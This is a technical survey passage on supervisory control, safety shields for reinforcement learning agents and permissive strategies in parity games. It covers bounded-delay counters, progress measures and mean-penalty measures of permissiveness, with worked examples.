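*On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar, 2019) describes classical supervisory control theory as enforcing safety while preserving the plant's existing liveness. Ramadge in 1989 and Thistle and Wonham in 1994 extended the theory to infinite event sequences, so that a specification can require events to recur. Thistle and Wonham related their work to Church's problem, the task of constructing a system from a logical specification of its inputs and outputs. Reactive synthesis grew out of that problem. For infinite event sequences, a greatest supervisor generally does not exist, and Schmuck and colleagues compute some correct solution instead.

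Schmuck and colleagues keep the nonblocking idea as an additional requirement. At every point, the plant and the supervisor must both still be able to meet their liveness conditions. This is worth demanding even from a controller that already has to enforce progress, because the controller could otherwise satisfy a specification of the form "if the plant does its part, the controller must do its own" by preventing the plant from doing its part. For example, a controller that has to clean a tank again and again, provided that the tank keeps running empty, could comply by always refilling it early. The additional requirement rules this out, but the algorithm for specifications given as Büchi automata then needs four nested fixed-point iterations instead of three. Schmuck and colleagues also point out that no objective of the kind used in reactive synthesis, including parity objectives, can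 express the requirement.

### Why an agent behind a safety shield may idle for ever

The safety shield of Alshiekh and colleagues keeps the agent safe but guarantees nothing else about where it goes. If a robot in the wait-or-go game receives a penalty for using energy and no reward for deliveries, its best policy is to wait for ever, and a safety shield will not intervene because waiting is safe.

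Rewarding the goal may not be enough to make an agent pursue it. Suppose an exit is 30 moves away, each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the exit gives 100 and waiting gives 0. Learning algorithms commonly discount later rewards, for example by multiplying a reward n steps ahead by 0.9ⁿ. From the start, the exit then adds about 4.2 to the total and the moves subtract about 9.6, so an agent that maximises its discounted reward stays where it is.

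A safety shield can also let the agent enter a region from which it cannot reach the goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment with three regions. Region A is harmless but has no route to the goal, every state in region B eventually leads to the goal, and region C carries a small risk of disaster. A shield that only prevents disasters blocks C and allows A. An agent that initially chooses among the three regions at random would learn about B in only a third of its episodes, and if rewards are rare, A can look attractive for a long time.

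### Shields that remove dead ends

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) constructs a shield that blocks dead ends as well as disasters. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state. The shield therefore tracks the belief support, the set of states the agent might be in. Updating this set requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

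The specification names states to avoid and states to reach. A policy wins if it enters the first set with probability 0 and the second with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could result lies in a chosen part W of the winning region. Junges and colleagues distinguish two properties of W:

- W is deadlock-free if every belief support in it has an action that is certain to stay in W.
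- W is productive if every belief support in it has a finite path to the goal that stays in W and uses only actions certain to stay in W.

A deadlock-free region is enough for safety, but it can include safe states from which the goal can't be reached. In a productive region, some path to the goal remains open from every state, as under a nonblocking supervisor.

These shields require a lot of computation, because the number of belief supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the environment into overlapping parts, compute a shield for each and allow only the actions that all the local shields allow. If a part does not contain the goal, they use its exits to neighbouring parts as the target for its shield. On a 16-by-16 grid with traps, this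 reduced the computation time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. On a 20-by-20 grid, the computation of a single shield timed out, while the divided version took 1,605 seconds.

The combined shield provably never lets the agent into a state it must avoid. It is harder to combine shields that keep the goal reachable. If one shield allows only a left route to the goal and another allows only a right route, each keeps the goal reachable, but an agent that must obey both has no route. The union of supervisors preserves the nonblocking property, but their intersection may not.

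Carr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a shield cannot force the agent to visit the goal, and that a visit is certain only under "mild assumptions", for which they cite earlier work. The assumption is fairness, which they defined in 2022. **A fair policy takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state that it visits infinitely often.** Under partial observability, "state" here means a belief support. Every fair policy that keeps to the shield then reaches the goal with probability 1, because a run that never reached the goal would keep returning to states from which allowed actions lead to it.

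Papers sometimes leave out the fairness condition. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) states that an agent that stays within a productive region is guaranteed to meet the specification. The 2025 paper defines a shield so that every policy that follows it wins. Both statements are true only of fair policies. In the wait-or-go game, a robot that waits forever stays in a productive region but never reaches g.

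### How much fairness asks of the agent

Junges and colleagues observe that a policy which randomises over all actions is fair, and conclude that most reinforcement learning policies are fair. This is reasonable for an agent that explores at a steady rate, but less so for one whose exploration keeps decreasing. Suppose that on its nth visit to w the robot goes with probability 1/2ⁿ and otherwise waits. Both actions always have positive probability, yet the probability that the robot never goes is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 0.29.

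After training, engineers often deploy a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. This policy is unfair if it keeps returning to a state where the shield allows two actions, because it always picks the same one. It may still reach the goal, but only because it learned to do so from the rewards.

Even a fair agent can take arbitrarily long, and both the 2022 and 2025 papers state that their guarantee does not bound the number of steps. A robot that goes with probability 1/100 at each step is fair, but it has a 0.37 probability of waiting through its first 100 steps. The experiments in the 2025 paper end each episode after 100 steps, so a fair agent could still fail in many episodes.

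### Who should decide when to make progress

Leaving progress to the agent makes the guarantee depend on the part of the system that is hardest to verify. A shield is useful because it works whatever the agent has learned, but fairness is a condition on the agent. Anand and colleagues argue that autonomous vehicles and mobile robots need shields that enforce liveness as well as safety, since reaching a charging station can be urgent when the battery is low. Leaving progress to the plant is easier to justify in supervisory control, because engineers can often check that a machine will finish what it starts but can rarely check this for a policy still in training.

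A shield that forces progress has to choose when to do so, and the specification does not set a time. The shield's designer usually doesn't know how harmful a delay would be, but the agent may learn this from its rewards, and an operator may already know it.

Any strategy that guarantees recurring completion is also nonblocking, because each of its histories continues to a completion. The greatest nonblocking supervisor therefore allows every move that any such strategy allows. An engineer can install this supervisor first and later, once the acceptable delay is known, add a rule that forces progress, without having to restore any move the supervisor had removed.

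This is a strong reason to compute the permissive layer first, but that layer is not always enough on its own. If the specification requires deliveries and nobody can guarantee that the agent will make them, something must eventually stop it from waiting.

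## Bounding the delay with counters

The simplest way to stop a controller from waiting forever is to set a deadline. A missed deadline can be detected after finitely many steps, so "make progress at least this often" is a safety objective and has a greatest winning strategy. Counters can provide either of two degrees of freedom. The designer can allow everything that meets a chosen deadline, or can require a **permissive** multi-strategy, which Bernet and colleagues defined in 2002 as a winning multi-strategy that subsumes every memoryless winning strategy.

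### A deadline in a Büchi game

For a chosen limit b, we build a larger game whose positions are pairs (v, c) of a vertex v and a counter value c from 0 to b. The counter is the number of vertices of priority 1 the token has visited since it last visited one of priority 0, including the current vertex. The players move as before, and each move updates the counter. A move that would push the counter above b leads to an unsafe position instead.

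This is a safety game with at most |V|·(b + 1) safe positions, where |V| is the number of vertices. Its greatest winning strategy gives the allowed moves for each vertex and counter value, so in the original game it is a multi-strategy whose only memory is the counter value. This multi-strategy wins the original game because a play that stays within the limit visits priority 0 at least once in every b + 1 moves. It also subsumes every strategy that stays within the limit, because such a strategy never reaches the unsafe position and so wins the safety game. In the wait-or-go game, a limit of b gives the strategy that allows at most b − 1 waits in a row.

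The strategy sometimes has to block a move before the counter reaches its limit. In the example of the robot that must keep returning to its dock, the environment can send the robot from the crossing either to the dock or back to the hall. If the limit is 2, the robot can leave the dock and enter the hall, which brings the counter to 1. Going on to the crossing would bring the counter to 2, which is within the limit, but the environment could then return the robot to the hall and bring the counter to 3. The strategy therefore blocks the move to the crossing. A limit of 3 allows one trip to the crossing after each visit to the dock, and a limit of 5 allows two.

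If the limit is too low, the controller may lose from vertices where it could win the original game. Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann (2014), in *Down the Borel Hierarchy*, point out that a limit equal to the number of vertices outside the target set is always high enough. A memoryless winning strategy never visits the same vertex twice between two visits to the target, since the play could then repeat that loop forever without reaching the target. Every higher limit also works and may permit more, but no limit is the most permissive.

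A designer who does not want to choose a limit can require only that one exists. *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) studies such objectives, called finitary, to construct controllers with bounded response time. A play meets the finitary parity objective if, for some number b, a smaller even priority follows each odd priority within b steps, with at most finitely many exceptions. The paper shows how to solve these games in polynomial time. But leaving the limit open brings back the original difficulty, since in the wait-or-go game every strategy with a fixed limit on waiting meets the finitary objective.

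Fixing a limit on the delay restores the most permissive strategy, but makes the controller's task harder. In a parity game, the controller may have to respond to several odd priorities at once, so the safety game needs a counter for each. According to *Games with Costs and Delays* (2017), deciding whether the controller can meet a given limit is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Meeting the best possible limit can also take exponentially more memory than just winning.

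### One counter for each odd priority

Bernet and colleagues count visits instead of steps. Let nₚ be the number of vertices with priority p. For each odd p there is a counter mₚ that runs from 0 to nₚ, and together the counters form a tuple (m₁, m₃, …, m_d), where d is the largest odd priority. All counters start at 0. When the token leaves a vertex of priority p, the tuple changes as follows:

- If p is even, every counter for a priority larger than p returns to 0.
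- If p is odd and mₚ is below nₚ, then mₚ increases by 1 and every counter for a larger priority returns to 0.
- If p is odd and mₚ is already full, the increase carries over to the next smaller odd priority, as on an odometer. If the counters from m₁ to mₚ are all full, the tuple overflows and stays that way.

For example, let n₁ = 1 and n₃ = 2, and start from (0, 0).

| Priority of the vertex the token leaves | New (m₁, m₃) | Reason |
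|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0, 1) | m₃ increases |
| 3 | (0, 2) | m₃ is now full |
| 3 | (1, 0) | carry into m₁ |
| 3 | (1, 1) | m₃ increases |
| 2 | (1, 0) | priority 2 resets m₃ but not m₁ |
| 1 | overflow | m₁ was already full |

If the last vertex had had priority 0, both counters would have returned to 0.

The positions of the product safety game are pairs (v, m) of a vertex and a tuple, and the controller must avoid overflow. There are |V|·(n₁ + 1)(n₃ + 1)…(n_d + 1) safe positions. Let σ be the strategy in the original game that keeps the tuple in memory and allows whatever the greatest winning strategy of the safety game allows.

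To see that σ wins, suppose a play never overflows but loses. The smallest priority p that occurs infinitely often is odd, and from some point on no smaller priority occurs. The counters from m₁ to mₚ can be read as a single number with m₁ as the leading digit. After that point nothing lowers this number, because priorities above p reset only counters for still larger priorities, and a carry can only raise it. Each departure from a vertex of priority p adds 1. The number has finitely many possible values, so the tuple must overflow, which contradicts the assumption.

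To see that σ is permissive, let τ be any memoryless winning strategy, possibly one that allows several moves at a vertex. Suppose that some play of τ visits an odd priority p more than nₚ times with no smaller priority in between. Only nₚ vertices have priority p, so the play visits one of them twice, and the stretch between the two visits is a cycle whose smallest priority is p. Since the moves that τ allows depend only on the current vertex, τ also allows the play that repeats this cycle forever, and that play loses. This contradicts the assumption that τ is winning. So under τ no counter goes past its limit, and the tuple neither carries nor overflows. Hence τ also wins the safety game, where the greatest winning strategy subsumes it, so σ subsumes τ in the original game.

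The second argument uses the strategy's lack of memory only to limit how often an odd priority can occur. Neider and colleagues observe that σ therefore subsumes more strategies than Bernet and colleagues set out to include. It subsumes every strategy, with any amount of memory, that never lets an odd priority p occur more than nₚ times without a smaller priority in between. The carry also allows other plays, such as the one in the table, which continues after a third visit to priority 3.

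In a Büchi game, every vertex of priority 1 adds to the counter, so the counter measures time. In other parity games, it counts visits to vertices of odd priority, which can happen at any time. For example, in the co-Büchi game where the controller must eventually stay at x forever but may leave x to visit y, only y has an odd priority, so σ lets the controller visit y once, after any number of steps at x.

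### The counters in the three-vertex game

In the three-vertex game of Bernet and colleagues, the losing loop runs through a, c and b, and only c has an odd priority. The only counter, m₁, takes the values 0 and 1. Leaving c adds 1 to it, and nothing resets it because a and b have priority 2.

| Vertex and counter | Possible next positions | Allowed by σ |
|---|---|---|
| a, 0 | (b, 0) or (c, 0) | both |
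| b, 0 | (a, 0) or (b, 0) | both |
| c, 0 | (b, 1) | (b, 1) |
| a, 1 | (b, 1) or (c, 1) | only (b, 1) |
| b, 1 | (a, 1) or (b, 1) | both |
| c, 1 | overflow | none, since the controller has lost |

Along the play a, b, a, c, b, a, b, the counter's values are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. On the last visit to a, the token can no longer go to c. Neither maximal memoryless strategy allows a second visit to c, so σ subsumes both.

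For this game, Bernet and colleagues describe a simpler permissive strategy that blocks the move from b to a once the play has passed through c. The strategy σ allows more, since the token can still go back and forth between a and b after visiting c. The construction also works with limits above nₚ, so a game can have many permissive strategies.

### A table with one tuple per vertex

The number of positions in the safety game grows exponentially with the number of odd priorities, but Bernet and colleagues show that a much smaller table is enough to describe σ. Tuples are ordered like numbers, with m₁ as the leading digit. If one tuple is smaller than another, it is still no larger after the same update to both, so it never overflows first. Each vertex v from which the controller can win therefore has a largest winning tuple M(v), and the controller also wins from v with every smaller tuple.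 The strategy allows a move to a vertex v′ if the updated tuple is at most M(v′). In the three-vertex game, M(a) = M(b) = 1 and M(c) = 0.

This works only because of the carry. Suppose instead that an overflow in any counter ended the play at once. With limits n₁ = 1 and n₃ = 2, another visit to priority 3 would then end the play at (0, 2) but not at the larger tuple (1, 0).

The table can be computed without building the safety game:

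1. Give every vertex the full tuple (n₁, n₃, …, n_d).
2. Pick a vertex v. If the controller owns it, take the largest tuple among its successors, and if the environment owns it, take the smallest.
3. Find the largest tuple that does not exceed this value after the update for v's priority. If it is smaller than v's current tuple, it replaces that tuple. If no tuple is small enough, mark v as lost.
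4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In the three-vertex game, every vertex starts at 1. Leaving c adds 1 and the tuple at b is 1, so the value at c drops to 0, while the other two values stay at 1.

With n vertices and d different priorities, the algorithm takes time of order n^(d/2+1) and space of order n·d·log n. In 2002 this matched the best known bounds for finding the winner alone. Bernet and colleagues found that their algorithm was the one Marcin Jurdziński published in 2000, which computes a **progress measure**, a label on each vertex that proves that the controller wins. Under some memoryless strategy, every move from a vertex of priority p must leave the digits up to p no larger than before, and must make them smaller if p is odd. A cycle whose smallest priority is odd cannot satisfy this, because after one round the label would have to be smaller than itself. The room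 left on the counters, which is the full tuple minus M(v), is a label of this kind. Jurdziński's algorithm therefore yields a permissive strategy as well as the winner.

### How much memory a permissive strategy needs

Bernet and colleagues left open whether a smaller memory would suffice. They noted that a memory of polynomial size would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games.

*Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, by Cristian Calude and four co-authors, made the first large improvement in 2017. It replaces the counters with a much shorter summary of the play, which correctly identifies the winner whenever the winner plays a memoryless strategy. *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games* (Jurdziński and Lazić, 2017) combines this way of counting with progress measures.

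*Universal trees grow inside separating automata* (Czerwiński, Daviaud and colleagues, 2018) puts these methods and the counters of 2002 into one framework. In each case, an automaton reads the priorities along a play and may reject it after finitely many steps. It must reject every losing play and accept every play that a memoryless winning strategy can produce in a game with n vertices. A deterministic automaton with these two properties can replace the counters in the safety game. The greatest winning strategy of that game is then permissive, for the same two reasons as before.

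Czerwiński and colleagues show that the smallest such automata are much smaller than the counters but still not of polynomial size. For games with 1,024 vertices and 20 priorities, ten counters that each run to 1,024 have about 10³⁰ combined values. The upper bound for the newer constructions is about 720 million, and the lower bound is 92,378. The lower bound applies to a memory that has to work for every game of a given size. A particular game may need far less, such as the three-vertex game, which needs only two counter values.

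### Muller games and other objectives

In a Muller game, the winner depends on exactly which vertices the play visits infinitely often, and the controller may need memory to win. If it does, there are no memoryless winning strategies for a permissive strategy to include. Bernet and colleagues suggested including every winning strategy up to a given memory size, but did not develop the idea. Neider and colleagues instead limited how close the environment comes to winning.

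For each set F whose recurrence would make the environment win, Neider and colleagues define a score, which is the number of times the play has gone through all the vertices of F since it was last outside F. The environment wins exactly when the score of one of these sets grows without limit and returns to 0 only finitely often. Robert McNaughton proved that a controller that can win a game with n vertices can keep all these scores at or below n!, and later work lowered the limit to 2. They therefore build a safety game, with at most (n!)³ vertices, in which the controller loses if any score reaches 3. The most permissive winning strategy of this safety game gives a winning strategy for the Muller game that subsumes every strategy that keeps the scores at or below 2.

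Their example can be pictured as a robot moving between a hall (vertex 1) and two rooms (vertices 0 and 2). The controller owns the hall and chooses which room to enter. The environment owns the rooms, and in either one it can stay or return to the hall. The controller wins if the play eventually stays in one room, or if it visits the hall and both rooms infinitely often. It loses if the play visits the hall and only one of the rooms infinitely often.

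Suppose the robot starts in the hall, visits room 0, comes back and enters room 0 again. The score of the set {0, 1} is then 2. If the environment keeps the robot there for one more step and then sends it back, the score reaches 3. The strategy therefore lets the robot choose either room at first, but makes it alternate from then on. It forbids a second visit to room 0 in a row, even though ten in a row would do no harm if the robot later went to room 2 and kept returning to both.

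The method extends to any objective for which a finite automaton can check a suitable condition on finite plays. Every infinite play that always satisfies the condition must win, and the controller must be able to maintain the condition from its whole winning region. Neider and colleagues list conditions that meet both requirements:

| Objective | Condition that is always strict enough to win and loose enough to maintain |
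|---|---|
| Büchi | at most as many steps between visits to the target as there are vertices outside it |
| Co-Büchi | at most one visit to each vertex outside the set where the play must settle |
| Parity | at most nₚ visits to each odd priority p without a smaller priority in between |
| Request-response, with r kinds of request | an answer to every request within \|V\|·r·2^(r+1) steps |
| Muller | no score above 2 for the environment |

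For a request-response game with 10 vertices and 3 kinds of request, the limit in the table is 480 steps. A designer may choose another limit that the controller can meet, and the method then gives the most permissive strategy that guarantees that limit.

### Is "enough" really enough?

A strategy can meet the memoryless standard while allowing very little freedom. In the wait-or-go game, the construction of Bernet and colleagues with the limit n₁ = 1 gives only the memoryless strategy of going every time, so it doesn't help an engineer who wants to leave the robot some freedom.

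The standard also depends on how the engineer models the game. An engineer could replace w with three vertices of priority 1, where waiting moves the token from the first to the second, then to the third, where it can stay. The robot can still either wait or go to g from each vertex, but a memoryless strategy can now wait twice before going to g, and the permissive strategy allows two waits. Chatterjee and colleagues consider it one of the main strengths of the classical, unbounded formulation of liveness that it doesn't depend on the size of the time step. Deadlines lack this independence, because halving the time each step represents also halves the time that a ten-step limit allows.

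These objections matter less when the limit comes from the application. If a battery lasts 200 steps, the requirement is to reach the charger within 200 steps, and the greatest strategy for that requirement forbids no move unnecessarily. But if the specification requires only that the charger be reached infinitely often, the designer has to invent a limit, and slightly longer delays would be just as harmless.

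A more serious difficulty is that a permissive strategy can rule out a second objective that an engineer adds later, even though Bernet and colleagues had this kind of refinement in mind. Suppose the controller can move from a vertex s to l or r, both of which lead back to s, and the first objective is to visit l infinitely often. Vertices s and r have priority 1, so the counter's limit is n₁ = 2. Going to r and back would bring the counter to 2, and the next move would overflow it. The permissive strategy therefore never goes to r. If the engineer then asks for infinitely many visits to r as well, no play of this strategy meets both objectives, although alternating between l and r would.

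Raising the limit to 3 solves the problem here, since the controller can then visit r once between visits to l. An engineer who knows both objectives from the start can solve the game for their combination. An engineer who does not know both can choose high limits, because raising a limit never removes a play that the strategy already allowed. However, higher limits also let an agent that learns within the strategy delay progress for longer.

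At run time, a shield needs less memory than the full safety game would take, because it stores only the current tuple and the table of largest tuples. Ten counters that each run to 1,024 fit into 110 bits, so a table for 1,024 vertices takes about 14 kilobytes. Computing the table is harder, because in the worst case it takes time exponential in the number of priorities.

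## Putting a price on blocked moves

In the wait-or-go game, each strategy Sₖ, which allows at most k waits in a row, is less permissive than Sₖ₊₁, so comparing strategies by inclusion gives a designer no reason to stop at any particular k. Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games*, proposed measuring permissiveness with a number. Every edge has a non-negative weight, and a multi-strategy incurs that weight as a penalty each time it blocks the edge. The most permissive winning multi-strategies are those with the lowest worst-case penalty. A designer can give a high weight to a move that an agent should almost always have, such as braking, and a low weight to one it hardly needs.

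### Reaching a target once

The 2009 paper deals with reachability objectives. The penalty of a play is the sum of the weights of the edges that the multi-strategy blocks at the controller's vertices along the play until the token reaches the target. The penalty of a winning multi-strategy from a vertex v is the largest penalty of any play that starts at v and follows the multi-strategy. The environment's edges never add to the penalty, because the controller cannot block them.

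In the paper's first example, the controller starts at a and has to reach a target:

- From a, the token can go to b (weight 5), c (weight 1) or d.
- From b, it can go to the target or to a losing vertex (weight 6).
- From c, it can return to a.
- From d, it can go to the target or to b (weight 2).

From b, the controller can win only by blocking the losing edge, which carries a penalty of 6. From d, it can either block the edge to b, for a penalty of 2, or leave that edge open and incur the penalty of 6 if the token goes to b. The lowest penalty from d is therefore 2.

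The lowest penalty from a is 7. To achieve it, the controller allows the moves to b and d and blocks only the edge to c. In the worst case the token goes to b, and the total is 1 + 6 = 7. Allowing only the move to d gives 5 + 1 + 2 = 8, because although the penalty from d is only 2, the controller must block the edges to both b and c. The controller can also allow the move to c for a while, because the loop through c adds nothing to the penalty. It must eventually block that move, since otherwise the token could go round the loop forever.

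### Computing the lowest penalty

One way to find the optimum is to treat each set of allowed moves as a single move. At a vertex v, the controller picks a non-empty set F of outgoing edges and adds the weights of the other edges to a running total. The environment then picks an edge from F. This gives an ordinary game in which the controller tries to reach the target with the lowest total. Such games have an optimal memoryless strategy, so the original game has an optimal memoryless multi-strategy. But the new game can be exponentially larger. For example, a vertex with 20 outgoing edges has 1,048,575 non-empty sets of them.

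Bouyer and colleagues avoid listing these sets. Let cⱼ(v) be the lowest penalty with which the controller can force the token from v to the target within j moves, or ∞ if it cannot. At the start, c₀ is 0 at the target and ∞ everywhere else. At a vertex of the environment, cⱼ(v) is the largest value of cⱼ₋₁ among the successors. At a vertex of the controller, sort the successors u₁, …, uₚ so that their values of cⱼ₋₁ never decrease. Allowing the successors with indices in a set I then gives the penalty

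Σ weight(v, uₛ) over all s outside I + the largest cⱼ₋₁(uₛ) with s in I,

and cⱼ(v) is the smallest penalty that any non-empty I gives.

Some optimal set consists of the first q successors in the order, for some q. If a set I contains one successor but omits an earlier one, adding the earlier one removes its weight from the sum and does not raise the maximum, because its value is no larger than that of the successor already in I. With 20 successors, the algorithm therefore has to check 20 sets instead of 1,048,575.

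In the example, the values develop as follows:

| Moves allowed, j | b | d | a | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 | ∞ |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

For a and j = 2, the sorted successors are d, b and c, with values 2, 6 and ∞. Allowing only d gives 8, allowing d and b gives 7, and allowing all three gives ∞. The algorithm can stop once j equals the number of vertices, because a play that follows a memoryless winning strategy never visits a vertex twice before the target. The algorithm runs in polynomial time.

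For a and j = 4, the value of c is now 7, so allowing all three successors gives 7, the same as blocking c. The algorithm may therefore produce a strategy that allows c on an early visit to a and blocks it on a later one, which requires memory. To remove the memory, Bouyer and colleagues find the visit to a given vertex with the lowest remaining penalty and, if several are equal, the one with the shortest remaining plays. They then make the strategy continue from every other visit to that vertex as it does from this one. The remaining penalty from a is 7 on every visit, and the remaining plays are shortest on the last visit, where the strategy blocks c, so the memoryless strategy always blocks c.

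### A lower penalty can mean fewer plays

A strategy with a lower penalty does not always allow more plays. If the controller blocks the edge from vertex d to b, the only play goes straight to the target, and the penalty is 2. If it leaves that edge open and blocks only the losing edge at b, there are two plays, and the penalty is 6. The second strategy subsumes the first, and is even the greatest winning strategy from d. The first has the lower penalty because blocking the edge to b, with a penalty of 2, removes the need to block the losing edge at b, with a penalty of 6. Bouyer and colleagues give this early cutting of branches as the reason their measure differs from inclusion. A designer who minimises penalties can therefore miss the greatest winning strategy even where one exists.

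Whether that is a fault depends on what the weights represent. If each block interrupts a human operator, it can make sense to close off a corridor where the operator would be interrupted repeatedly. Closing it off is a drawback if the designer wants to leave room for later refinement.

Two strategies can also have the same worst-case penalty even though one allows more moves. From a, the controller can allow the edge from d to b without raising the penalty above 7, because the token can already go from a to b directly. The algorithm blocks this edge anyway because it also minimises the penalty from d. If the system always starts at a, an engineer can put the edge back.

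### When later blocks count for less

The designer may consider an early block more restrictive than a late one. Bouyer and colleagues model this by discounting, which multiplies the weights blocked at step n by λⁿ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. They also consider the mean penalty, the total divided by the length of the play. Under either measure, an optimal multi-strategy may not exist.

The example has a single vertex besides the target, and the controller can stay there or move to the target. Blocking either move has weight 1. If the controller never blocked anything, the token could stay forever, so every winning strategy blocks the loop at some point. Blocking it after n steps gives a discounted penalty of λⁿ. With λ = 0.9, waiting 50 steps reduces the penalty to about 0.005. Waiting longer always lowers it, but no winning strategy reaches 0. Without discounting, the penalty is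 1 no matter when the controller blocks the loop, so blocking it at once is optimal.

An optimal strategy can also exist but require memory. Suppose the environment first sends the token to one of two vertices. At one, the controller must block a losing edge of weight 2 before it can move safely to the target. At the other, it must eventually block a loop of weight 3. Blocking the losing edge incurs an unavoidable penalty of 2λ. A memoryless strategy must block the loop immediately, so its worst-case penalty is 3λ. A strategy that can count may wait until the penalty for blocking the loop is no more than the penalty for blocking the losing edge. With λ = 0.9, the penalty is 1.8 for the losing edge and about 1.77 for blocking the loop at step 5, so a strategy that blocks the loop at that step is optimal.

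For both measures, the controller can get arbitrarily close to the optimum using only two memoryless strategies. The first keeps the penalty as low as possible while avoiding the losing vertices, and the second forces the token to the target. The controller follows the first for k steps, then switches to the second. If the second strategy's total penalty is at most C, discounting reduces its contribution to at most λᵏC, which tends to zero as k grows. Deciding whether the controller can get arbitrarily close to a given penalty is in both NP and coNP, so yes and no answers both have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

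### Penalties for recurring progress

Neither summing nor discounting the weights works well for the wait-or-go game. Suppose that blocking the wait at w has weight 2, and consider the play in which the controller waits whenever it may. Under a winning strategy, this play must still leave w infinitely often, and it leaves only when the strategy blocks the wait. The sum is therefore infinite for every winning strategy. With discount factor λ, the first forced departure adds 2λⁿ if it comes after n waits. The total is therefore always positive, but delaying the departures brings it as close to 0 as one likes, so again there is no optimum.

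In their 2011 paper on parity games, Bouyer and colleagues use the long-run average. The mean penalty of a play that meets the parity objective is

lim sup as n → ∞ of (1/n) × the weights blocked at its first n vertices,

and the mean penalty of a losing play is ∞. The mean penalty of a multi-strategy is the supremum over all its plays, so it is finite only if the strategy wins.

The worst play under Sₖ repeatedly waits k times, incurs a penalty of 2 when the strategy blocks the next wait, goes to g and returns. Each round takes k + 2 moves, so the mean penalty of Sₖ is 2/(k + 2), which falls towards 0 as k grows. It is 1 for S₀, 0.2 for S₈ and 0.02 for S₉₈.

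A winning strategy can also reach an average penalty of exactly 0. In an example that works like the wait-or-go game, Bouyer and colleagues block the loop once every k moves and let k grow with the number of visits to the priority-0 vertex. In the wait-or-go game, the strategy "wait at most n times before the nth delivery" works this way. If the robot always waits as long as it may, the first m deliveries take m(m + 1)/2 waits and 2m other moves, with a total penalty of 2m. The average is therefore 4/(m + 5), which is about 0.04 after 100 deliveries and tends to 0 as m grows. A robot that sometimes leaves early does no worse, because the strategy blocks nothing in those rounds.

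No strategy with finite memory has mean penalty 0 in this game. With M memory values, a winning strategy can allow at most M − 1 waits in a row. If it allowed M, some memory value would occur twice during the M + 1 consecutive visits to w, so the strategy would also allow waiting forever. A controller that waits whenever it is allowed to therefore incurs a penalty at least once in every M + 1 moves, and its average penalty is at least 2/(M + 1). The strategy Sₖ, which needs k + 1 memory values to count the waits, achieves this bound.

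The infinite memory is not much of a practical obstacle, because a 64-bit delivery counter would not overflow in any robot's lifetime. The bigger problem is that the optimal strategy permits longer and longer delays. Before the thousandth delivery, the robot may wait a thousand times. A designer who finds this unacceptable can allow a small positive penalty instead. In this game, a tolerance of 0.02 means choosing S₉₈ or another strategy that is no stricter in the long run. The designer still has to make up a number, as with a deadline, although a rate of intervention may be easier to justify.

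Bouyer and colleagues prove that every parity game with mean penalties has an optimal multi-strategy. The reachability games of the 2009 paper lack this guarantee because they stop at the target, so a forced move after n steps leaves a positive average. A parity game never ends, so later and longer rounds can bring the average down to zero in the limit.

### What an average overlooks

An average over an infinite play ignores any finite part of it. A strategy could forbid waiting until the robot has made a million deliveries, then start the optimal strategy, and its mean penalty would still be 0 even though it had blocked a million harmless waits. Allowing 2n waits before the nth delivery instead of n also gives a mean penalty of 0, although it is strictly more permissive by inclusion. In the wait-or-go game, every optimal strategy has other optimal strategies that are strictly more permissive,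 so the optimum is never unique.

With co-Büchi objectives, the mean penalty can completely fail to reflect how much freedom the controller has. In the game with vertices x and y, the controller may leave x only finitely often. Give the edge from x to y weight 1 and consider the strategy "leave x at most k times". Once a play has used up its k departures, the strategy blocks the edge at every step, so the mean penalty is 1 whatever the value of k, and no winning strategy does better. A designer who looks only at the mean penalty therefore has no reason to allow even one departure. More generally, Bouyer and colleagues show that a memoryless strategy is optimal in co-Büchi games with averaged weights, and their translation extends this result to multi-strategies with mean penalties.

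### Solving parity games with mean penalties

Bouyer and colleagues compute the lowest mean penalty by translating the game into a mean-payoff parity game, in which the controller uses an ordinary strategy and tries to maximize the long-run average of the weights along the play. A play that fails the parity objective has payoff −∞.

The first translation again turns sets of allowed moves into single moves. Choosing a set F at a vertex leads to a new vertex, where the environment picks an edge from F. The payoff for choosing F is −2 times the total weight of the blocked edges, with the factor 2 included because each original move now takes two moves. The new vertices have the largest priority in the game, so they do not change the smallest priority that recurs. The environment makes the choices that the multi-strategy leaves open, which accounts for the worst case.

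This translation is exponential for the same reason as before. A second one stays polynomial by going through the edges one at a time:

1. The controller allows or blocks the next outgoing edge, paying its weight if it blocks it. It may not block all of them.
2. If the controller allows the edge, the environment either makes it its provisional choice or keeps an earlier one. It has to take the first allowed edge.
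3. After the last edge, the token moves along the environment's final choice.

Here the environment must react to each edge before it knows which others the controller will allow, but Bouyer and colleagues prove that this does not put it at a disadvantage. In the first translation, the environment can play optimally by fixing a ranking of each vertex's successors and always taking the highest-ranked one available. It can follow the same ranking when the edges come one by one. A vertex with 20 outgoing edges now needs at most 1,323 extra vertices instead of 1,048,575.

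It follows that deciding whether some multi-strategy has a mean penalty of at most a given number is in NP and coNP, like deciding the winner of an ordinary parity game. An optimal strategy can need infinite memory, but it only alternates between memoryless parts, some of which keep the average penalty low while others force a visit to a good priority. A proof that the answer is yes can therefore be short, since it needs to describe only these parts. The growing length of the rounds follows a fixed rule. A memoryless strategy for the environment is enough to prove that the answer is no.

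The paper also gives an algorithm that finds the lowest mean penalties exactly, using a recursion on the smallest priority p in the game:

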